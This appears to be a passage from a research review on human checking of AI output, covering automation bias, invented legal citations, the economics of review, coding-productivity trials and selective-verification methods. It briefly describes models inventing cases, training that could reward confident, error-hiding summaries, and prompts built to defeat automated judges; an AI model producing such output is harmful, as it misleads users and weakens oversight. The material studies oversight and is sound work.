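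This suggests that the specialists didn't copy wholesale, but it gives little evidence about whether they caught errors. If the chatbot was wrong about one patient in twenty and the specialists copied every mistake, 95% of the notes would be unaffected, and the classifier would probably still fail. The reports and the notes disagreed on only 3% to 6% of items, which could mean that the chatbot was usually right or that the specialists tended to agree with it. A better test would include only the patients for whom the chatbot was wrong.

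### Whether long use weakens reviewers

Most of these studies lasted a few hours, and none shows how years of reviewing a machine's work affect a person. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing gradually causes people to lose the skills the job requires.

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on agents, which request the user's approval for actions as they work. The user has to check that these actions are safe while trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and it requests permission so often that users start approving requests without reading them. They cite a study of experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The audits of coding benchmarks show that tests often accept incorrect work.

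Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers use approvals and other user reactions to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later errors harder to notice. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

The most direct evidence that skills decline comes from colonoscopy, though Sánchez found only one such study. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without software assistance in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

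A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts. If the effect is real, reviewers who lose skill by relying on a machine would also become more likely to accept its mistakes, because skill seems to protect against automation bias. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced.

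Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts in several steps that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them. The third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on users' preferences is a poor way to achieve it if users prefer agreeable, confident answers.

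The reply about adaptation is the least convincing. Even if agents are harder to follow than search results, people may still be able to learn when to distrust them. Much of the evidence on agents is users' own accounts of losing concentration. Sánchez is more cautious about the medical studies. He concludes that they show relying on AI can impair performance, but not how large or lasting the effect is. He adds that researchers seldom design trials to detect harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm doesn't show that relying on AI is safe.

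### Fabricated citations in court

People sometimes miss errors that are easy to check. Lawyers, for example, file briefs that cite cases a language model has invented. Reading a case to see whether it supports an argument takes time, but finding out whether it exists takes only a search of a legal database. A lawyer who does the search should miss almost no invented cases, because they won't be in the database.

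Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide database of court decisions about such filings. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a legal software vendor, counted 1,492 US entries by October 2026, of which 587 involved a lawyer. Many of the other filings come from people who represent themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

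These figures don't measure how often lawyers fail to check. With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI and check properly. The numbers could also rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases.

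In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court asked for an explanation, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a trial, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The three rounds of AI review should have caught the invented cases if each had been an independent check with access to a legal database. A model that only rereads a brief can judge whether a citation looks real, and these looked real enough to fool the lawyer.

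On 24 November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city and been dishonest about where they came from. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the suspension was also for other misconduct, including neglect of clients. According to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026), the court also objected to her use of seven real cases, which either lacked the words she quoted or did not support her argument. A database search would have exposed the four invented cases, but someone had to read the seven real ones to find those errors.

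Lawyers had a duty to verify their filings before AI tools existed. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its contents. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer who let others file papers under his name that he hadn't written or reviewed. The court treated the duty as one he couldn't delegate. The head of the Ohio State Bar Association's grievance committee told WVXU that citing a fake case is a clear ethical violation whether or not AI produced it. Some courts now state the duty to verify explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a new rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

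UNC Law Library also cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools that retrieve source documents hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, so people who use these tools still need to check the output.

A reviewer's miss rate depends on how often they do the check and how good the check is. A lawyer who looks up every citation in nine briefs out of ten, and catches every invented case in those nine, has a miss rate of 10% if the errors are spread evenly across the briefs. The rate will be higher if the lawyer skips the check on the most rushed briefs, since these probably contain the most errors.

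### What helps

Mitchell and colleagues collect many proposals for keeping reviewers alert, but do not test them. The evidence for most remedies is thin.

One proposal is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's, so that it can't influence their first judgment. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment followed this procedure and still did worse than the model. But their initial answers were little better than guesses, so they had good reason to give them up. A specialist with a well-founded opinion might keep it. The experiment can't show how much deciding first helps, because it had no group that saw the model's answer immediately.

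Half of the participants also read arguments from the model for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. They generally moved less toward the model's answer, which suggests the arguments made them more sceptical without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Half of all participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI imitating their questioning strategy did much better on similar questions. The possible bonus had no significant effect on accuracy.

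Explanations have mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

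Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone. Part of the gain came from the model itself, which was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. One analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still found a benefit from the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, found no significant benefit.

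Results were much worse with the list of five diagnoses. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. Listing alternatives seems to have made radiologists trust the first one more, although it might be expected to make them consider the others.

Training alone is not enough. All 44 physicians in the trial with inserted errors had completed a course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn notes that invented citations also keep appearing in lawyers' work despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and professional courses.

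Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This makes it easier to measure a miss rate when real errors are rare. If a manager adds 40 planted errors to a thousand outputs from a model that is right 99% of the time, and the reviewer misses 20 of them, the reviewer's miss rate is probably between 35% and 65%. The reviewer also sees an error in about one output in 20 instead of one in 100, which may help them stay attentive.

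The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's real mistakes. If the planted errors are cruder, the reviewer will seem better at catching mistakes than they are, and may learn to spot only the planted ones. Someone must also remove the planted errors before the output is used. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge staff rather than to decide when they need a break.

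The most reliable remedy may be to have software do routine checks, such as looking up case names, because its accuracy does not decline with repetition. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider this approach for courts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and Charlotin offers a program that checks references before a lawyer files them.

That would leave lawyers with the harder part of the job, deciding whether the real cases support the argument. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) warns that automating routine medical cases leaves clinicians with the most difficult ones while making them more complacent and less practised. Similarly, a lawyer might feel less need to read the 60 cases once software has confirmed that they all exist.

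## What checking costs and when it cancels the gain

A check can catch most errors and still take more work than it is worth. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong, how much harm a wrong output does and how much work the check takes.

### The break-even point

Let L be the loss from an error that gets through, r the cost of repairing an error that the check catches, and C the cost of one check. Without a check, a model with accuracy p causes an average loss of (1 − p)L per output. With a check, the user pays C every time. The check misses a share f of the wrong outputs, which cost L each, and catches the rest, which cost r each. The average cost per output is then

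C + (1 − p)(fL + (1 − f)r)

Checking every output is cheaper than checking none when

(1 − p)(1 − f)(L − r) > C

The left side is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by the saving from catching it. The formula omits correct outputs that the check rejects.

Suppose a building supplier has a model draft price quotes. A wrong quote costs $1,000 if it reaches the customer and $50 to fix beforehand. A colleague catches 80% of wrong quotes and misses the rest (f = 0.2). Each check takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $20. Checking saves money only if the error rate is above 20/(0.8 × 950), or about 2.6%, which is an accuracy below about 97.4%. At that error rate, a thousand quotes contain about 26 errors. The colleague catches about 21 of them, which saves about $20,000, the same as the cost of the thousand checks.

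If a wrong quote costs $100,000, checking pays until the model is right about 99.975% of the time, or wrong once in 4,000 quotes.

| Accuracy | No check, L = $1,000 | Check, L = $1,000 | No check, L = $100,000 | Check, L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $44 | $10,000 | $2,024 |
| 95% | $50 | $32 | $5,000 | $1,022 |
| 99% | $10 | $22 | $1,000 | $220 |
| 99.99% | $0.10 | $20 | $10 | $22 |

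A supplier that moves from a 90% model to a 99% model but still checks every $1,000 quote pays $22 per quote, instead of the $10 it would pay without the check.

The break-even point of 97.4% is sensitive to the other assumptions. It falls to about 97.0% if the colleague also rejects 5% of correct quotes and each false alarm wastes $50 of work. It falls to 94.7% if errors become harder to catch as they become rarer, so that f rises to 0.6.

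### Compared with doing the work by hand

Even when checking is worthwhile, the supplier might do better without the model. At 90% accuracy and L = $1,000, a checked quote costs $44, plus the model's running costs. A salesperson who takes an hour to write a quote costs $60, so the model saves money. If a quote takes only half an hour, the salesperson costs $30, which is cheaper than the model if the salesperson makes no mistakes. If 2% of the salesperson's quotes are wrong, the average loss adds $20, and the total of $50 is again more than the model's $44.

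With L = $100,000, nearly all of the $2,024 comes from errors the check misses. A salesperson who is wrong less than about 2% of the time is then the better choice, and the cost of their time hardly matters.

Checking also limits how much time a model can save. If writing a quote takes an hour and checking one takes 20 minutes, a person who checks every quote can produce at most three times as many as before, even if the model is instant and always right. If checking takes as long as writing, the model saves no time.

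Checking an answer is much faster than producing one when the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. It can take a day to find the bug that makes a program crash, but only one test run to confirm that the fix works. Looking up a cited case is similarly quick.

Checking takes a lot of work when the reviewer has to repeat the reasoning. A legal memo on whether a client can withdraw from a contract may be wrong because it overlooks a clause or a recent judgment. The reviewer can't spot the omission from the memo alone, so they have to read the contract and search the case law, which is most of the work of writing the memo. Code is similar when the reviewer doesn't know the rest of the program. A change can look sensible and still break another part, and the reviewer won't see this without learning how that part works.

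### Experienced developers and AI tools

Software development offers the best evidence on these costs, because developers' tools record much of what they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large, mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

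Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a two-hour task would take about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. The Decoder reports that developers using AI spent less time coding and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. According to *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, they accepted less than 44% of the generated code without changes. Reviewing was only one part of the extra time, so the 19% slowdown doesn't measure the time spent checking alone.

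These were also hard conditions for an AI tool. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main tool, before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or how later models would perform.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across 4,867 developers, those with access to an AI tool completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Less experienced developers gained the most. The tool suggested code as the developer typed, and such suggestions are usually short enough to check at a glance, which may partly explain the better result.

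METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

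METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it shows that the work around AI output can use up all the time that AI saves.

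### Code review at one company

Developers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague can review before the changes join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

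The company reached the goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, based on comparisons between developers and their colleagues in the same month.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

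| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did not review less in total. If the shares apply to the whole increase in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

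Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than similar ones by the same developer. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers worked. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests to read could cause the same delay without spending longer on any of them.

Quality did not obviously fall. The company accepted nearly as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that many of the skipped reviews would have caught little. If a bad change is easy to undo, L is small, and skipping the review may be sensible. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues note that their measures miss service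 failures, code that is hard to maintain and defects that nobody has fixed yet, so the results rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

The company is also an unusually favorable case for AI, with no limit on tool spending and many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories fits the earlier slowdown on mature projects.

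People also seem to review AI-assisted work less in open-source software, but the evidence is less clear. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people write with AI's help close without an explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code get less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in projects from 224 organizations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. For pull requests with such signs, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

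### From code to finished software

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and giving users a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they adopted successive AI tools, and compared each one with a similar developer a year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by 180%, projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by only 30%.

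The gap between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the contrast. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. In a simple model with this elasticity, where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people can't process any more.

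Human review is part of this bottleneck, but the study doesn't separate it from testing, design and decisions about what to release. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that puts twice as many improvements into each release produces more even if that number stays the same.

New apps have become more common on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, although hardly at all on one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Faster checking would help with poor apps only if it led developers to fix or drop them, and it wouldn't help users find apps sooner.

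The effect may be larger inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

### What workers report

Surveys often cover rework, which is different from review. In the break-even formula, review is C, which the user incurs for every output, while rework is mostly r, which the user incurs only when an output is wrong.

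IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms* cites a January 2026 survey of 3,200 leaders and employees by Workday, a business software company. The survey found that about 37% of the time AI saved went into rework. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 66% of respondents named output that is "almost right but not quite" as their biggest frustration. That figure shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how many hours the problem takes.

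The 37% figure depends on how accurately people estimate the time they saved. A worker who thinks AI saved ten hours and spends 3.7 of them on rework seems to be 6.3 hours ahead. If AI saved only four hours, the worker is just 0.3 hours ahead. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study made a larger error, because they thought they had saved time when they had lost it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this gap because people use AI to do tasks quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. It also warns that even the lower figures may be too high.

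Logs and transcripts have a similar weakness if nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate that time for seven of its staff. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x on tasks where they used a coding agent, but the author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

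### Cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the bottleneck to the whole economy. They argue that AI makes work cheaper to produce much faster than people can make it cheaper to check, so more and more work will be cheap to produce and too expensive to verify. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + D))

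cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first equation, H is how complex and hard to measure the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and D is a company's private data. The cost falls as K, A or D grows. In the second, w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience and t is the time before anyone can see whether the work was right. That time can be milliseconds for an error reported by a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, or years for a venture capital investment that fails.

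A more experienced reviewer needs less time but usually earns more. Doubling a reviewer's experience halves the cost of checking if the wage stays the same, but raises it by half if the wage triples.

A company automates a task if that costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to check it if the check costs less than the company's budget for it. This gives four groups of tasks:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
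|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger is in the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies have a reason to automate tasks anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. For example, if each wrong quote costs the supplier $1,000 and its customers another $9,000, the supplier stops checking once the model is more than 97.4% accurate. If it had to count the full $10,000, it would keep checking until the model reached 99.75%. Between those two points, dropping the check is profitable for the supplier but leaves the supplier and its customers worse off in total.

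Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts. If AI takes over beginners' tasks, fewer people will gain the experience that reviewing requires. S then falls and checking becomes more expensive, just as there is more to check. They call this the Missing Junior Loop.

### Evidence and objections

Some of these premises have more support than others. Human review fell behind at the company that He and colleagues studied, which also moved much of that review to software. But this shows only that review capacity grew slowly at one company over about a year, not that it has a lasting limit.

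The fall in production costs is less straightforward than in the model. At the same company, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold over the same period, to about $19. Developers were probably giving the tool a larger share of the work, so the price of the same work may still have fallen, but AI output isn't close to free.

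Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that junior work is being lost. In that study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, and the gap was 19% in an August 2026 update. They also cite research on robotic surgery, where trainees got less practice in the operating room and had to find other ways to learn. Neither finding shows that reviewers will be worse in ten years, because that depends on whether beginners can learn in another way, such as through the simulated practice that Catalini and colleagues recommend.

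Other parts of the model are assumptions. For example, the paper has no data showing that the cost of checking rises in proportion to the time until the truth comes out. The authors justify this assumption by treating a reviewer as responsible for an error until someone discovers it. That reasoning fits an investor better than an editor, who can read an article once and move on.

A more serious problem is that the economic model counts only verified AI work as productive, so an agent that is right 99.9% of the time adds nothing to output if nobody checks it. In the break-even formula, by contrast, checking becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more accurate, so a company may stop checking simply because errors have become rare. The Runaway Risk Zone includes both this fairly harmless case and the dangerous one, in which errors are common and checking is still too expensive. Catalini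 and colleagues could reply that a company that never checks cannot know how accurate its agent is. That is a good reason to check some outputs, but not all of them.

Shan Kulkarni, a software executive whom IT Brew interviewed, expects reviewing AI output to take less work for at least some tasks as models improve and agents review one another. Catalini and colleagues object that a model may share the blind spots of the model it checks, as model judges often do. Automated review has spread without a visible fall in quality, which gives Kulkarni some support, although the available measures of quality are crude.

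Better tools could also make human checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues list this among the forces that could prevent the outcome they fear, and they suggest tools that condense an agent's behavior into signals an expert can judge quickly. If such a tool cut the cost of checking a quote from $20 to $2, with everything else the same, checking every $1,000 quote would be worth the cost until the model reached 99.7% accuracy, up from 97.4% without the tool. The supplier would then have reason to check more quotes.

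## Checking only some outputs

Under selective review, a person or a program checks only the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. Improving the model can help with this, because a model that gives some warning of its own errors makes outside checking less work.

Suppose that a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a company can review only 200. Its reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. If the company picks the 200 at random, they contain about 20 errors, so the reviewer catches about 16 and about 84 remain. If the company instead uses a score to pick the 200 outputs most likely to be wrong, and these contain 60 errors, the reviewer catches 48 and 52 remain. The reviewer would have to check about 600 randomly chosen outputs to catch as many.

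Of the 52 remaining errors, the reviewer saw and missed 12. The other 40 are among the 800 outputs that nobody reviewed, so even a perfect reviewer would leave them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this group:

error rate among unreviewed outputs = e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

The error rate among unreviewed outputs is e(1 − R)/(1 − b), where e is the overall error rate, R is the share of errors that the score selects for review and b is the share of outputs reviewed. If e is 10%, R is 60% and b is 20%, this rate is 0.1 × 0.4/0.8, or 5%, compared with 10% under random selection. With e and b fixed, R determines this rate, so a vendor who advertises both a high R and a low error rate among unreviewed outputs is reporting the same finding twice.

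Checking some outputs can be worthwhile even when checking all of them isn't. For the building supplier in the previous section, checking every $1,000 quote from a model that is right 99% of the time cost $22 per quote, compared with $10 without checks. If the supplier can use a score to select a tenth of the quotes that contains 80% of the errors, and checks only those, the average cost falls to about $5.90 per quote.

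In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model sorted the treatment of 136 patients into successive courses. To reduce the residual error to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they went in random order, 62% if they started with those on whom the model reported least confidence, and 46% if they used a score based on the evidence. The study counts every clinician's answer as correct, so it leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes.

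### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to review every output whose confidence score is below a threshold. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) uses two thresholds. A cheap "weak" check gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to an expensive "strong" check, such as a person. The method treats the strong check as always right.

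If the score is calibrated, an output with score w has probability w of being correct. Suppose a strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong output costs $10, and rejecting a correct one costs $4. Accepting the output then costs $10(1 − w) on average, and rejecting it costs $4w. Accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.9, rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.25, and the strong check is cheapest in between.

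A calibrated score may still not help identify which outputs to doubt. To reduce the number of strong checks, the scores must also often be close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

Selective Strong Verification adjusts its thresholds as it runs, since real scores may be badly calibrated. Suppose the user wants to accept at most 15% of wrong outputs. Each time the strong check finds a wrong output, the method raises the acceptance threshold by 0.85 of a step if the output scored above it, and lowers it by 0.15 of a step otherwise. These changes balance out when 15% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. The rejection threshold is adjusted the same way, using correct outputs.

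The method also sends a small random share of high-scoring outputs to the strong check. Without this sample, the acceptance threshold could be far too low and no one would know. If the share is 5%, each error found this way counts 20 times, because it represents about 20 such errors.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the miss rate stays below the target plus a margin. This holds whatever the questions, the model or the weak check. But the margin can be wide. With 1,000 wrong outputs, a 10% random share and a step size of 0.05, their formula gives a margin of 35 percentage points at 95% certainty, so a 15% target guarantees only that the miss rate is below 50%. With 100,000 wrong outputs, the margin is about 3 points. In their experiments, though, the error rates settled near the 15% target.

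The guarantee is also an average over all outputs, so the miss rate on one kind of question can be much higher. As with any check, the error left after checking depends on the model's accuracy.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit can make the rest unsolvable:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
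| Selective, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the method saved almost half of the strong checks and solved about one fewer puzzle per hundred. The weak scores were less decisive on the hardest MATH problems. The method solved 60% of those with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% when 2.8 were used.

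*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an automated judge in a similar way, to keep the share of a model's unsafe responses that escape human review below a chosen limit. On a benchmark that includes prompts designed to defeat automated judges, two versions of the method slightly exceed that limit.

### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between two models can serve as a warning when no good confidence score is available. Suppose a second model answers the same 1,000 questions and also gets 100 wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model gets 90 of the first model's 100 errors right. The models then disagree on at least 180 questions, and reviewing those questions catches at least 90 of the first model's errors. But if both models give the same wrong answer to 50 questions, reviewing their disagreements catches at most 50 of the first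 model's errors.

Disagreement between models therefore can't be relied on to reveal errors unless the models tend to make different mistakes, and the model judges described earlier often made the same ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a computer simulation that rejected an output if any of four checkers objected. The share of wrong outputs accepted fell from 76% with one checker to 40% with four, but this took four times as much checking. The researchers had made the checkers' blind spots independent of one another, so real models would probably do worse.

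### From a cheap model to a person

A cascade starts with a cheap model and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one, then to a person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tested a cascade using two versions of Llama, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 8 billion.

After the small model answers, one of the two models judges whether the answer is correct, and the system compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Using 100 labelled examples, the system converts this comparison into an estimated chance that the answer is right and measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is very uncertain, the system sends the question to a person. Otherwise, it releases the answer if the estimated chance is high and sends the question to the larger model if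 it is low. The system sends the larger model's answer to a person if the estimate for that answer is too uncertain.

The design assumes that the small model is cheaper and less accurate, that writing an answer costs much more than reading one, and that every answer is either right or wrong. It has no guaranteed error rate. The rule also doesn't require the larger model's answer to have a high chance of being right, so the system releases an answer with an estimated chance of only 40% if confidence in that estimate is high.

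Fanconi and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy the two-model part of the cascade gained per unit of extra computing cost. The table compares this with the gain from using the larger model for every question, with standard errors after the ± sign:

| Judge of the small model's answer | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |
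| Larger model | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |

The cascade was clearly worthwhile on the two sets of school science questions when the larger model did the judging, but it had no measurable advantage on the two sets of medical exam questions. In a simulation that added the human expert, the cascade had a lower total penalty for errors, computing and referrals than either model alone on three of the four sets. The simulation gave a referral to a person a tenth of the penalty for an error, which may be far too low or too high for a particular use.

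### Choosing between checkers

A weak check that works well on easy questions may fail on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends Kiyani and colleagues' method to several weak checkers of different cost. For each answer, the system picks a checker at random, favoring those that have done well so far. It combines the checker's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one, then applies two thresholds. The system becomes less likely to pick a checker that is expensive or that the strong check contradicts.

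The method limits wrong acceptances and rejections under the same weak assumptions, again with a margin. It also limits "regret", the total loss in cost and accuracy compared with always using the best single checker. The limit on expected regret grows with the square root of the number of answers, so with four times as many answers, the total limit doubles and the limit per answer halves. If all the checkers are poor, however, matching the best of them is of little use.

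In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and two small Qwen models served as weak checkers, at 10% and 20% of the cost of a strong check. The target was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. For each measure, the table gives the better result of the two single checkers, then the result with routing:

| Dataset | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted | Cost per answer (strong check = 1) |
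|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.8%, 73.3% | 58%, 16% | 0.34, 0.31 |
| ZebraLogic | 75.0%, 85.5% | 56%, 18% | 0.37, 0.37 |
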